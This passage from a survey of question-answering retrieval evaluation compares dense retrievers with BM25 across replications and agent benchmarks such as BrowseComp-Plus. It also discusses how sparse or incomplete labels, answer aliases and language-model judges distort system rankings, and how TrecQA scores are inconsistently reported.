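DPR scores higher on every benchmark except SQuAD, although its lead on CuratedTrec is only seven questions. A version of DPR trained on four datasets together reached 49.4% on CuratedTrec, but its reader also had extra training on Natural Questions, so that result does not isolate the effect of the retriever. Karpukhin and colleagues attribute DPR's lower score on SQuAD to the word overlap between the dataset's questions and passages and to the small number of articles it draws on.

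DPR's win on TriviaQA counted against the idea that word matching is better when the question writer knows the answer. *A Replication Study of Dense Passage Retriever* (Ma, Sun and colleagues, 2021) soon put that win in doubt. The team used the released DPR models and wrote the rest of the software themselves. DPR performed as reported, but BM25 did much better than had been reported. The table gives recall at 20, with the DPR model trained on several datasets.

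| Questions | BM25, original paper | BM25, replication | DPR, replication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 59.1 | 62.9 | 79.5 |
| TriviaQA | 66.9 | 76.4 | 78.9 |
| WebQuestions | 55.0 | 62.4 | 75.0 |
| CuratedTrec | 70.9 | 80.7 | 88.8 |
| SQuAD | 68.8 | 71.1 | 52.0 |

BM25 gained nearly 7 points on average. Ma and colleagues could not explain the gain because the original BM25 code was not public. The original BM25 may have been poorly tuned, although Karpukhin and colleagues report tuning its two settings. Liu, Hashimoto and colleagues (2021), in *Dense Hierarchical Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering*, reran BM25 on their own division of Wikipedia into passages. Their figures are 1 to 6 points higher than the original ones but lower than those in the replication.

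The stronger BM25 also changed the final-answer scores. DPR still led on Natural Questions, 41.2% to 36.3%, but BM25 now led on TriviaQA, 58.8% to 57.5%, even though the reader had trained on passages from DPR. As in ORQA, the learned retriever did better on questions from real searches, and BM25 did better on questions whose writers knew the answer.

BM25 scored 36.3% on Natural Questions, higher than ORQA's 33.3%. ORQA's reader received five blocks per question, while the reader in these experiments could receive many more passages. Comparing published scores for whole systems would therefore have hidden the advantage ORQA's retriever had over BM25 when both were used with the same reader.

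### Higher recall without more correct answers

On TriviaQA, DPR found the answer more often than BM25 but led to fewer correct final answers. This may be because DPR's wrong passages are harder to reject. In an example from Liu and colleagues, the question is who wrote the first declaration of human rights, and the expected answer is Cyrus, the Persian king. DPR returned a passage about John Peters Humphrey, whom a reader could easily accept as the answer because he wrote the first draft of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights.

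The effect of longer passage lists fits this explanation. As Ma and colleagues gave the reader more BM25 passages, exact match kept rising. With DPR's passages on Natural Questions, it peaked and then fell, even though more passages always raise recall. This resembles a later finding by Amiraz and colleagues that stronger retrievers return more distracting passages.

Ma and colleagues also combined the two retrievers by adding their scores. On Natural Questions, the top 20 lists of BM25 and DPR share only about two passages, so each finds answers that the other misses. The combination raised recall at 20 from 79.5% to 82.7%, but exact match stayed at 41.2%. They then kept the same models but changed how they chose among the reader's candidate answers, using a method that also used the retriever's scores. This raised exact match to 44.0%, an improvement that recall does not measure.

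### Rare names

Even on questions with no hints, a learned retriever can do much worse than BM25. *Simple Entity-Centric Questions Challenge Dense Retrievers* (Sciavolino, Zhong and colleagues, 2021) turned facts from Wikidata, a public database, into plain questions such as "Where was Arve Furset born?" The resulting set, EntityQuestions, covers 24 kinds of fact, with up to 1,000 questions for each. The table gives recall at 20.

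| Questions | DPR, trained on Natural Questions | DPR, trained on four sets | BM25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 80.1 | 79.4 | 64.4 |
| EntityQuestions, all kinds | 49.7 | 56.7 | 72.0 |
| Place of birth | 25.4 | 41.8 | 75.3 |
| Someone's child | 19.2 | 33.8 | 85.0 |
| Capital city | 77.3 | 78.9 | 90.6 |

DPR did well on names that occur often in Wikipedia and much worse on rare ones, while BM25 was less sensitive to how common a name was. BM25's word weights favour rare names. DPR has to place the name correctly among millions of others in its vector space, including many that were not in its training data.

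Sciavolino and colleagues then trained DPR on questions about places of birth, using names that shared no words with those in the test. Recall on the test questions rose from 25.4% to 73.9%, almost level with BM25. DPR could therefore handle new names after training on that kind of question. But its recall at 20 on Natural Questions fell from 80.1% to 62.8%. Training on both sets together reduced this loss, but also reduced the gain on place-of-birth questions.

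Most of the problem lay in the passage vectors. Retraining only the passage encoder gave 72.8%, compared with 45.4% for retraining only the question encoder. Before this retraining, the vectors of passages that answer birthplace questions were so close together that the question's vector could hardly separate them.

These experiments measure retrieval but not final answers, and a template that repeats the exact name favors BM25. But they show that DPR's lead on Natural Questions is weak evidence of how well it handles other kinds of simple questions. *Search-by-Answer Bias in Retrieval Models* (2026) still lists less common names as a difficulty for learned retrievers, and cites work from 2025 that reduced the problem by adding outside knowledge about the names.

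### The same agent with two retrievers

BrowseComp-Plus (Chen et al.) is a fixed-corpus benchmark that lets researchers swap the retriever that a research agent uses. Its 830 questions come from BrowseComp, which tests agents on the live web.

To build the BrowseComp-Plus corpus, the researchers asked OpenAI's o3 for web pages that support each answer, and annotators checked them. The researchers then had a model split each question into about seven simpler ones and added Google's results for these as distracting documents. Like MS MARCO's corpus, this one is therefore full of search results for the benchmark's own test questions. BrowseComp-Plus also lacks 436 of the original 1,266 questions, mostly because o3 or the annotators could not assemble the evidence.

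In the main experiment, each search returned five documents, cut to their first 512 tokens. The learned retriever was Qwen3-Embedding-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters.

| Agent | Correct with BM25 (%) | Correct with learned retriever (%) | Searches with BM25 | Searches with learned retriever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 55.9 | 70.1 | 23.2 | 21.7 |
| o3 | 49.3 | 63.5 | 25.9 | 24.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 28.7 | 42.9 | 19.5 | 18.4 |
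| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19.0 | 28.7 | 7.4 | 6.0 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 15.5 | 36.1 | 11.2 | 10.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.5 | 33.0 | 10.6 | 9.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 14.6 | 35.4 | 10.4 | 8.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 14.3 | 36.8 | 10.0 | 9.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 3.5 | 10.4 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Every agent in the table answered more questions correctly with the learned retriever than with BM25, and all but the weakest needed fewer searches. The ranking also changed. Of the five models ranked between gpt-oss-120B and Qwen3-32B, Gemini 2.5 Pro came first with BM25 and last with the learned retriever.

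Chen and colleagues also gave two models all the supporting documents instead of having them search. GPT-4.1 then answered 93.5% of the questions correctly and Qwen3-32B 83.3%. When the models had to search with the learned retriever, GPT-4.1 answered more than three times as many questions correctly as Qwen3-32B, which searched less than once per question on average. A benchmark that supplied the evidence would not have shown most of this difference.

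More searching improved accuracy but did not remove the effect of the retriever. With the learned retriever, raising the reasoning setting of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20B from lowest to highest increased its searches from 1.9 to 23.9 per question and its accuracy from 13.4% to 34.6%. With BM25, accuracy rose from 4.1% to 21.1%. BM25 at the highest setting therefore beat the learned retriever at the lowest, but was still 13.5 points behind the learned retriever at the highest.

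As a check, Chen and colleagues added millions of other web documents, making the corpus nearly 100 times as large. Qwen3-32B's accuracy fell from 10.4% to 7.1% with the learned retriever and rose from 3.5% to 5.4% with BM25. The learned retriever still did better, but its lead shrank from about 7 points to less than 2. The researchers tested only two weak agents this way, so the size of the gap for a strong agent on a large corpus is unknown.

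### BM25 with suitable settings

As with DPR, later work found that the BM25 baseline had been weak. In *Revisiting Text Ranking in Deep Research*, Meng, Ou and colleagues (2026) noticed that Chen and colleagues had used the default values of k₁ and b, which do not suit documents of about 5,000 words. The k₁ setting controls how much repeated words add to a document's score, and b controls how much the document's length lowers it.

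Changing BM25's defaults (k₁ = 0.9, b = 0.4) to k₁ = 10 and b = 1 gives more weight to repeated words and penalises long documents more. In a document of average length, ten occurrences of a word score 5.5 times as much as one, up from 1.74 times. In a document twice that length, a single occurrence scores 52% of what it would in an average one, down from 84%. The new settings favour documents about the subject over long ones that mention it in passing.

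The table gives gpt-oss-20B's accuracy with different search components. Each passage has at most 250 words, and monoT5 reorders the top 50.

| Search component | Correct (%) |
|---|---|
| BM25 on documents, default settings | 25.9 |
| BM25 on documents, k₁ = 10 and b = 1 | 50.6 |
| BM25 on passages, default settings | 57.2 |
| BM25 on passages, then monoT5 | 68.9 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B on documents | 42.1 |
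| Qwen3-Embedding-8B on passages | 41.7 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B on passages, then monoT5 | 55.9 |

With new settings, BM25 goes from far behind the learned retriever to well ahead of it. Meng and colleagues chose these settings using the test questions, and they warn that this may overstate BM25's performance. The result on passages does not have this problem, because it uses the default settings.

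They attribute BM25's success to the queries that agents write. For example, gpt-oss-20B searched for `"90+7" attendance 61700`. Such keyword strings suit exact matching, whereas many learned retrievers were trained on full questions like those in MS MARCO. The learned methods improved when another model rewrote the queries as questions. Lee and colleagues explained their results by who wrote the questions, but that matters less here than who writes the search queries.

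When the agent was GLM-4.7-Flash, another open model, two retrievers beat BM25's score of 44.5% on passages. SPLADE, which assigns weights to words, scored 46.6%, and ColBERTv2, which keeps a separate vector for each word or piece of a word, scored 46.4%. Both preserve more information about individual words than a retriever with one vector per passage, such as Qwen3-Embedding-8B, which scored 35.7%.

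Weak baselines remain a risk in other areas of search. *The Fusion Tax* (2026) compared implementations of BM25 on seven collections and found that one popular program scored between 0.01 and 0.20 lower on NDCG than the standard one. On a COVID-19 collection, the popular program scored 0.459 and the standard one scored 0.656.

### Whether strong agents need a strong retriever

Two studies from May 2026 suggest that the choice of retriever matters less for capable agents. In *Rethinking Agentic Search with Pi-Serini*, Hsu, Yang and Lin (2026) gave agents a BM25 search adjusted for long documents, along with tools for browsing up to 1,000 results and opening documents. GPT-5.5 answered 83.1% of BrowseComp-Plus questions correctly. GPT-5 answered 74.6% correctly, slightly above the 73.0% that Hsu and colleagues measured for Chen and colleagues' run of GPT-5 with the learned retriever.

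The tools and the time limit changed along with the retriever, and Hsu and colleagues did not try a learned retriever with their tools, so this comparison does not isolate the retriever's effect. In a cleaner experiment on 100 questions with GPT-5.4, changing only BM25's settings raised accuracy from 64% to 82%. The result supports BM25 as an alternative to learned retrievers, but also shows that a strong agent still gains a lot from better search.

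Hsu and colleagues also argue that the agents often failed to use what the search had found. GPT-5.5's searches returned 94.7% of the evidence documents and Claude Haiku 4.5's returned 94.1%, but the two models answered 83.1% and 54.8% of the questions correctly. These recall figures count everything in lists of up to 1,000 documents, most of which the agents never looked at. GPT-5.5 saw at least an excerpt of 73.6% of the evidence documents, compared with 58.2% for Claude Haiku 4.5. Part of the difference in accuracy may come from how the models chose which results to look at, a task similar to answer selection.

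In *Beyond Semantic Similarity*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) removed the retriever and let agents search the files with command-line tools such as grep, which finds exact strings. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, accuracy rose from 69.0% with the Qwen3-Embedding-8B retriever to 80.0% with the command-line tools. The agent with the retriever failed on 176 questions that the agent without it answered correctly. In 142 of these cases, it had found at least one gold document, so finding one was often not enough to answer the question.

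The method depends on a small corpus. When Li and colleagues doubled the corpus to 200,000 documents, accuracy on a sample of 100 questions fell by 13.6 points. At 400,000 documents, accuracy was 37.5% and the agent used 122 tool calls per question, up from 39. Wikipedia has more than 5 million articles, over ten times as many.

There is also direct evidence that finding the right document remains decisive. *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (2026) compared agents on all 830 questions of BrowseComp-Plus. On the 366 questions where some agents retrieved gold evidence and others did not, those that did were right 73.8% of the time and the others 2.2%. If those two rates stayed the same as recall rose, each extra point of recall would add about 0.7 points of accuracy. That may overstate the effect, because an agent that searches well may also read well.

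The same study found that on questions where agents disagreed, those that answered correctly made 14 fewer searches on average. Many searches may be a sign that an agent is stuck. In some of the 175 runs examined in *Rethinking Reasoning-Intensive Retrieval* (2026), agents got stuck because the retriever kept returning the same passages on a related topic, even after they had rephrased the query in very different ways.

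Results on other tasks are mixed. *ScholarCatalyst* (2026) tests whether systems can find the papers that inspired a piece of research. A retriever's top 100 results contained 70% of these papers, and agents that searched further recovered almost none of the rest. An agent that wrote its own text-search commands kept only 8% of the papers the retriever had found, the opposite of Li and colleagues' result. In *Agentic-R* (2026), a retriever trained for search agents beat the next best by only 2 to 3 points of exact match, averaged over several question sets. The comparison includes only good retrievers, so it does not show how much worse an agent would do with a poor one.

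A longer context lets a model read more results, which can reduce the difference between retrievers. In the replication by Ma and colleagues, DPR's lead over BM25 in recall on Natural Questions fell from 16.6 points with 20 passages to 7.8 with 100. In *SAGE* (2026), a test on scientific papers, returning ten results per search instead of five raised the average score of an agent using BM25 from 75.8 to 81.2 over four fields.

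Gao and colleagues found that even a few distracting passages can draw a model's attention away from the right one. The extra text also takes up space in the model's context. According to Meng and colleagues, gpt-oss-20B's context holds about 16 full documents from BrowseComp-Plus. The whole corpus contains about 786 million tokens, roughly 6,000 times what this model can read at once. With SPLADE as the retriever, the agent reached an answer within its limits on 82% of questions when it received the openings of documents, and on 98% when it received short passages.

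## Re-judging answers that the labels missed

When a system searches a whole corpus, most scoring programs count unlabelled text as wrong. In the TrecQA experiment of Sequiera and colleagues, more than nine out of ten retrieved sentences were unlabelled. A new kind of retriever is more likely to lose points for good texts this way, because retrievers similar to those used to build the collection mostly return texts that assessors have read.

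### Pooling

The usual remedy is pooling, which TREC introduced in the 1990s. Each participant submits one or more runs, each containing one system's ranked results for all the questions. Assessors then read every document near the top of any pooled run. All other documents count as irrelevant, on the assumption that many good and varied systems together will have found most of the relevant ones.

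*Can Old TREC Collections Reliably Evaluate Modern Neural Retrieval Models?* (Voorhees, Soboroff and Lin, 2022) tested this assumption on a 1999 collection of about 525,000 documents and 50 search topics. Assessors had read the top 100 documents from each of 71 runs, or 86,830 documents in all. The researchers added two BM25 runs, three runs from neural systems and 52 old runs that had not been in the pool. The top 50 results of these runs contained 3,842 unjudged documents, and new assessors found only 158 of them (about 4%) relevant.

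To compare rankings before and after such a change, researchers use Kendall's τ (tau), which is

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs.

The share of pairs in the same order in both rankings is (1 + τ)/2, so a τ of 1 means the rankings are identical and a τ of 0 means half of the pairs are reversed. When Voorhees and colleagues added the new labels, τ between the old and new MAP rankings of the 134 runs was 0.993, so the ranking based on the old labels was fair to the new systems.

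The new systems were not strong, however. The learned retriever was trained on MS MARCO and came 96th, well below plain BM25. A better one might find more unjudged relevant documents, though it would have to rank many of them above the known ones to change its score much. The old pool also included runs by people who refined their searches by hand. Those runs were the only source of 1,131 of the 4,728 relevant documents, and the added runs recovered fewer than 100 of these.

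### TREC's question answering labels

Pools for question answering were much shallower. In 2002 and 2003, each system returned only one document per question, so the pool had a depth of one. Researchers used NIST's answer patterns and its lists of supporting documents to score new systems, although NIST had not meant them for that purpose.

Lin (2005), in *Evaluation of Resources for Question Answering Evaluation*, found that scoring answers automatically against lists of supporting documents was unreliable. For the 2002 questions, the lists averaged four documents per question. When a person answered 100 of the questions by hand from the same corpus, these supposedly perfect answers received an accuracy of only 0.53, mainly because many of the supporting documents were not on the lists.

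Lin then treated each team as a newcomer by removing the documents that team had contributed. The best run of 2003 fell from 0.649 to 0.446 and would have come seventh.

Two new runs might still be comparable with each other if their scores dropped by about the same amount. To check this, Lin removed the contributions of two runs at a time and compared their scores. For 2003, this put 49 pairs in the wrong order whose official scores differed by more than 0.05, roughly the margin of error, compared with 13 when the full lists were used. For 2002, the number rose only from 38 to 48, so most of those errors came from the automatic scoring, not the missing documents.

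Ignoring the supporting document creates the opposite problem, since a document can contain the right words without answering the question. One system took its answers from the web and then searched TREC's corpus for support, but found none for about a quarter of its correct answers. Scoring the answer alone could therefore inflate accuracy by a third.

Lin suggested building fuller lists by searching for words from the question together with the known answer. For the question of which volcano destroyed Pompeii, only 28 documents in the corpus contain both "Pompeii" and "Vesuvius", so a person can read them all. But this method misses texts that express the answer indirectly. For example, an article dated 20 January 1994 says that Friday is the 70th anniversary of Lenin's death, which gives the date of his death without mentioning 1924.

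### One marked passage among millions

MS MARCO has far fewer labels per question than TREC. Its editors did not have to label every passage that answers a question, so Bajaj and colleagues call the labels incomplete. In the ranking task, 94% of the 6,980 development questions have only one labeled passage in a corpus of 8.8 million.

In *RocketQA*, Qu, Ding and colleagues (2020) took the passages that their learned retriever ranked highest for 100 questions and checked by hand those not marked as correct. About 70% of these unmarked passages answered the question or were highly relevant. For example, one question asks about the test for a ruptured Achilles tendon, and the marked passage names the Thompson test. The retriever's first result also names this test, but it counts as wrong because it isn't marked.

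Missing labels also damage training. Learned retrievers are trained to reject misleading passages, which researchers often take from the top results of an earlier search, leaving out only the passage marked as correct. When Qu and colleagues did this, MRR fell from 0.333 to 0.260, probably because the retriever was learning to reject correct answers. MRR rose to 0.364 when they used a slower model, which reads the question and passage together, to remove passages that were likely to be right.

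### What people preferred

In *Shallow pooling for sparse labels*, Arabzadeh, Vtyurina and colleagues (2021) asked whether the marked passage is at least the best one. For each of the 6,980 questions, they took the top result of a neural ranking system that was more than a year old and stood 30th on the public leaderboard. This result was the marked passage for 1,868 questions. For the other 5,112, paid workers saw the two passages side by side, without knowing which was which, and chose the one that better answered the question.

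They preferred the system's passage in 58.6% of the 5,112 cases. When the question was "what are the steps to a waltz dance", for example, the system's passage described the whole basic step, while the marked passage gave only the leader's part and referred to a missing diagram.

To check the workers' judgments, Arabzadeh and colleagues also had them compare the marked passage with the system's second choice on questions where the system and the editors agreed. The workers preferred the marked passage 65.7% of the time. Single judgments are noisy, but noise alone would not produce a consistent preference for the system over so many questions. A system that always put the marked passage first would score a perfect 1.0 on MS MARCO, but people would more often prefer the results of the system in 30th place.

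The next experiment tested the effect on the leaderboard. For 500 questions, Arabzadeh and colleagues pooled the top passages of 11 runs with the marked passage and had workers compare every pair. The passage that won the most comparisons became the new label. The table gives MRR under both sets of labels for the ten best runs they could obtain.

| Run | Leaderboard position | MRR, original labels | MRR, preferred passages |
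|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 0.401 | 0.507 |
| B | 4 | 0.395 | 0.564 |
| C | 5 | 0.388 | 0.583 |
| D | 9 | 0.386 | 0.504 |
| E | 10 | 0.372 | 0.496 |
| F | 11 | 0.370 | 0.570 |
| G | 12 | 0.366 | 0.520 |
| H | 13 | 0.361 | 0.562 |
| I | 30 | 0.354 | 0.546 |
| J | 34 | 0.344 | 0.499 |
| Always the marked passage first | – | 1.000 | 0.332 |

Run A falls from first to seventh. Over all 16 runs that Arabzadeh and colleagues rescored, τ between the two rankings is 0.65, so about 82% of pairs keep their order. But 19 of the 21 pairs that change order are among the ten runs in the table. These ten form 45 pairs, and only 26 of them keep their order, which is not much better than chance. The original labels were good enough to separate good systems from poor ones, but they were of little use for choosing among the good ones.

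Some of the changes may be due to chance, since there are only 500 questions and the workers often disagreed. The new labels also come from the top passages of the runs being compared, which puts the five weaker runs outside the pool at a disadvantage.

### Sparse labels against fuller ones

The TREC Deep Learning track offers a second comparison, because it scored the same runs with both MS MARCO's labels and the grades of NIST's assessors. According to *Overview of the TREC 2019 deep learning track*, the assessors first read the top ten results of every run. A program then used their grades to choose the unjudged passage most likely to be relevant, and repeated this for at least another 100 passages. The assessors continued as long as a large share of what they read was relevant. The final set has 9,260 judged passages for 43 questions, or about 215 each.

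Even with this method, the organisers dropped six of the 52 questions in the passage task because more than 60% of the passages judged for each were relevant, a sign that many more relevant passages remained unread.

Craswell and colleagues compared the ranking of runs by MRR on MS MARCO's labels with their ranking by NDCG on NIST's grades. They report agreement as the percentage of pairs of runs that appear in the same order in both rankings.

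| Year | Passage runs | Document runs |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | τ = 0.68 (84%) | τ = 0.69 (85%) |
| 2020 | τ = 0.69 (85%) | τ = 0.46 (73%) |
| 2021 | τ = 0.51 (76%) | τ = 0.43 (72%) |

In 2021, the passage run that scored highest on the labels, at 0.373, came 13th on NIST's grades, while the run that came first on NIST's grades scored only 0.206 on the labels. The disagreement comes partly from the measures, since MRR depends on one passage and NDCG on the first ten, and partly from document runs that had learned to favour pages from the first version of MS MARCO.

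The marks contain false positives too. NIST's assessors graded some of the marked passages independently of the editors, and decided that 33% of them in 2020 and 41% in 2021 did not answer the question. The 2021 figure is based on only 46 passages, and the organisers had by then transferred the marks to a new version of the corpus. Even so, the editors and assessors often disagreed about what counts as an answer.

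NIST's own labels became less complete when the corpus grew in 2021, because there were more relevant passages but the budget for assessors did not increase. The organisers warned researchers that many passages further down the rankings were unjudged. For the last two years of the track, they concentrated the assessors' time on passages and removed duplicates. Craswell and colleagues credit these changes with making the collection more complete and more reusable.

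### How sparse labels can rank systems

Sparse labels have a good defence. Suppose each question has five equally good passages and the editor marked one of them at random. A flawless system ranks the five first, in any order, and its expected score on MRR is

(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + 1/5) / 5 ≈ 0.46.

A system that puts one useless passage above the same five scores 0.29. Both scores are far too low, but they are in the right order. With a few dozen questions, the editor's chance choice of which passage to mark could hide the difference, but over several thousand this effect would mostly average out. *Mr. TyDi* (2021), a multilingual retrieval benchmark with about one labelled passage per question, uses this kind of argument to predict that fuller labels would change the scores but not the main findings.

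The TREC comparison therefore makes MS MARCO's labels look slightly less reliable than they are, because it uses them on only 40 to 60 questions a year. On the public leaderboard, which uses thousands of questions, the top places are quite stable. In *MS MARCO: Benchmarking Ranking Models in the Large-Data Regime*, Craswell, Mitra and colleagues (2021) drew 1,000 random sets of questions from the existing ones. The best passage run came first in 73% of the draws and never fell below third.

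This shows that the result does not depend on which questions happened to be in the test. It can't reveal a bias that affects all of the questions, because every draw uses the same marks. In a second test, the same researchers used 45 questions that did not count towards the document leaderboard. Out of about 40 runs, the leading run's expected rank was fourth on the marks and fifth or sixth on NIST's labels. The researchers suggest that some rivals had trained on earlier TREC labels, but accept that the leaderboard may not fully predict performance under other labels.

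The averaging argument works only if the marked passage is chosen at random from the good ones, or at least without favouring any particular system. *Human Preferences as Dueling Bandits* (2022) tested something close to this with the 63 passage runs of TREC 2021. It repeatedly drew sparse labels at random from NIST's relevant passages and compared the resulting order of the runs with their order by NDCG. In 95% of the trials, τ was between 0.485 and 0.735. MS MARCO's labels gave 0.513, near the bottom of that range, and the passages people liked best gave a value near the top.

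The same paper also ranked the runs by a score based on people's preferences. Sparse labels for the preferred passages reproduced that ranking with a τ above 0.8, compared with a τ below 0.5 for MS MARCO's labels. The higher agreement is partly expected because the preference labels and the score come from the same judgments, but the comparison with NIST's grades does not have that problem. A single label per question can work well if it is on the best passage.

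Large differences between methods also remain when the labels change. Systems built on pretrained language models beat traditional ones on both MS MARCO's labels and NIST's grades. Gaps of a point or two between leading systems may not remain.

Arabzadeh and colleagues propose keeping one label per question but updating it. Whenever a new system ranks an unjudged passage first, people would compare it with the currently labeled passage and label the better one. Each comparison would cost about 24 cents at the rates the researchers paid. But someone would have to keep doing this for as long as the benchmark is in use, and MS MARCO had no plan for it.

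### Right answers in the wrong words

Labelled answer strings can miss correct answers, just as labelled passages can. The reference answer to "Who is the Chief Executive Officer of Apple?" in Natural Questions was "Timothy Donald Cook", so a system that answered "Tim Cook" got no credit under exact match. A reading comprehension test limits the problem because every system takes the answer from the same passage. A system that searches a corpus may find the fact in a text that uses another name, and a system that writes its own answers may use any wording.

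Si and colleagues (2021), in *What's in a Name?*, looked up each reference answer in Freebase, a public database of facts, and accepted every alternative name listed there. "Sun Life Stadium" gained five others, including "Joe Robbie Stadium". They scored the same system, a DPR retriever with a BERT reader, before and after the change.

| Questions | Reference answers with a match in Freebase (%) | Exact match, original answers | Exact match, with alternative names |
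|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 72 | 34.9 | 36.4 |
| TriviaQA | 88 | 49.9 | 54.7 |
| SQuAD | 32 | 18.9 | 19.6 |

For TriviaQA, the alternative names in this table come from Wikipedia. The gain is largest on TriviaQA, where most answers are names. Si and colleagues checked 50 newly accepted answers from each set and judged at least 47 correct in every set.

The method can't recognise a date in another format, a paraphrase or a more precise answer, so it finds only some of the correct answers that were rejected. Si and colleagues report that in a 2020 competition for question answering systems, people rated nearly a third of the answers that did not match the reference as definitely or possibly correct. At that rate, a system with an exact match of 50% could have a true accuracy as high as 66%.

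Accepting alternative names can let in wrong answers. One SQuAD question asks for the semi-official nickname of Everton football club, and the answer is "the people's club". The database also lists "Everton F. C." as a name for the club, but that doesn't answer the question. When Si and colleagues used alternative names to find more training passages, only 31 of 50 sampled SQuAD passages supported the answer, against 48 of 50 for Natural Questions. The reader trained on the added passages got slightly better on Natural Questions and slightly worse on SQuAD.

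A correction of a few points matters most when it differs between systems. A reader model that copies names from Wikipedia will often use the same form as a reference answer that came from Wikipedia. A language model that answers in its own words may match the reference less often even if it is correct just as often, so exact match can favour the reader model.

### Language models as judges

People cannot read every new passage and answer that systems produce, so researchers have begun to use models to judge them. In *RocketQA*, an early example, Qu and colleagues used the slower model's labels only where it was very confident, and their manual check found that more than 90% of those labels were right. Joren and colleagues later used a model as a rater.

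*Synthetic Test Collections for Retrieval Evaluation* (2024) goes further, with a version of the TREC 2023 test in which language models write the questions and GPT-4 judges the passages. The paper also tested the machine-written questions separately from the machine judging, and the judging mattered far more than who had written the questions. When sparse labels replaced NIST's assessors on the machine-written questions, τ with the ranking of systems on real questions fell from 0.82 to 0.16, so only 58% of pairs of systems kept their order. There were too few questions for the luck in sparse labels to average out.

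A model that disagrees with an assessor is not necessarily wrong, given how often NIST's assessors disagreed with MS MARCO's editors. What matters for a comparison of systems is whether the judge makes the same errors for all of them. Suppose systems X and Y both answer 70% of the questions correctly. The judge accepts every correct answer, 10% of X's wrong answers and 30% of Y's, perhaps because Y is built on the same model as the judge and makes mistakes that the judge would also make. The scores are then

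X: 0.70 + 0.30 × 0.10 = 0.73

Y: 0.70 + 0.30 × 0.30 = 0.79.

Y appears to lead by 6 points, although the judge marks 94% of all the answers correctly. These numbers are invented, but they show why high overall agreement with people is not enough. Researchers need to measure agreement separately for each system they compare.

The problem is worst when the same model both ranks and judges passages. A re-ranker that sorts passages by the judge's scores gets the best possible result on its candidates, whether or not those passages answer the question. A better ranker that disagrees with the judge can only score lower. Human labels can cause a similar circularity, as with the document runs that preferred old pages.

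Researchers can use models without this circularity. Qu and colleagues used their model's labels only for training and tested the retriever on the editors' marks. In the TREC track, a program chose which passages the assessors read next, but people assigned every grade. Such a program can still leave good passages unread, but it can't mark a wrong passage as right.

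## What the record of published scores shows

Published scores are observational evidence, because nobody controlled which methods, training data or computers the research groups used. The record still shows how fast scores rose and what people concluded from the rise.

### Which questions count in TrecQA

Papers that report results on TrecQA do not all test on the same questions. The Association for Computational Linguistics' list of results, *Question Answering (State of the art)*, divides them between two versions of the dataset, which share training questions but differ in their test questions. The raw version has 100 test questions. The clean version has 68, because it leaves out questions without a correct candidate answer or without an incorrect one. Wang and colleagues had already dropped such questions in 2007, but they then deleted all candidates of more than 40 words, which probably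 left some of the remaining questions with only correct or only incorrect answers.

*A Review on Deep Learning Techniques Applied to Answer Selection* (Lai, Bui and Li, 2018) reports 1,517 candidates in the raw test set and 1,442 in the clean one. The 32 questions missing from the clean set therefore had 75 candidates in total, or about two each, compared with about 21 each for the other 68.

Leaving out questions changes MAP even if the system stays the same. Suppose a test has five questions, and a system's average precision on three of them is 1, 0.6 and 0.5. The fourth question has only correct candidates, so every ranking scores 1, and the fifth has only incorrect ones, so every ranking scores 0. MAP over all five is 3.1/5 = 0.62. Without the last two questions it is 2.1/3 = 0.70, and without only the fifth it is 3.1/4 = 0.78.

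The same arithmetic gives an idea of what the 32 questions were like. If n of them have only correct candidates, then

raw MAP = (68 × clean MAP + n) / 100.

One system in the ACL list scored 0.762 on the raw version and 0.777 on the clean one, which implies that about 23 of the 32 questions are impossible to get wrong. Another scored 0.780 and 0.801, which implies about 24. If the number is about 24, the other 8 are impossible to get right, and even a perfect system would score only about 0.92 on the raw version.

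Yet the list includes a raw score of 0.950 from 2020. This score probably leaves out the eight impossible questions. The same system scored 0.936 on the clean version, which would correspond to a raw score of 0.953 if averaged over 92 questions instead of 100. If so, even two scores labelled "raw" may not be comparable.

Smaller discrepancies are common. *ASBERT* (Shonibare, 2021) reports 69 development questions in the clean version instead of the usual 65, and 241 WikiQA test questions instead of 243. *Double Retrieval and Ranking for Accurate Question Answering* (Zhang, Vu and Moschitti, 2022) uses 237 WikiQA test questions because it also excludes questions with only correct candidates.

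Zhang and colleagues also replaced TrecQA's test set because earlier systems had reached its ceiling. The best MRR on the clean version is 0.978, equivalent to ranking a correct sentence first for 65 of the 68 questions and second for the other three. Zhang and colleagues pooled all of TrecQA's questions, dropped those without an answer and randomly divided the rest into 816 for training, 204 for development and 340 for testing.

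The new test is five times as large, but it probably loses much of the human judging that was one of TrecQA's strengths. People judged the candidates for at most 276 of the original questions, and a program labelled the rest by matching answer patterns. The new split has 1,360 questions, so the program must have labelled the candidates for about four fifths of them, unless somebody judged them again. Pattern matching can mark a sentence as correct just because it contains the answer's text.

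### The word-overlap baseline

*Questionable Answers in Question Answering Research* (Crane, 2018) adds the idf-weighted word-overlap baseline, which involves no learning, to the table of published TrecQA results. The baseline's MAP of 0.701 is higher than all eight results listed before the 2013 system of Yih and colleagues, which scored 0.709. By this account, nine years of work on grammar and word meaning had not improved on the baseline.

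The comparison is less clear than it looks, because Yih and colleagues measured only 0.598 for the same kind of baseline. They used the scoring program of earlier papers, which counted 72 questions and marked four of them wrong for every system. If the other 68 are those of the clean version, adding the 24 questions that nobody can get wrong would raise their baseline to about

(72 × 0.598 + 24) / 100 = 0.67.

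So most of the gap between the two baselines may come from the choice of questions. The same conversion raises the 2007 system of Wang and colleagues from 0.603 to 0.67, and the best of the other older systems that Yih and colleagues list from 0.631 to 0.69. Word overlap still scores higher than both, but its lead over the better one shrinks from about 0.07 to about 0.01. Two more results from 2013, at 0.678 and 0.686, would overtake it after conversion if they also used the old scoring. The claim that word overlap kept up with other systems until about 2013 still holds, but only by a small margin.

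Neural networks still depended on shared words. The network in *Deep Learning for Answer Sentence Selection* (2014) had a MAP of 0.569 by itself, below the lower of the two baselines. With two word counts as extra inputs, it scored 0.711, 0.002 above the previous best.

### Gains smaller than the effect of chance

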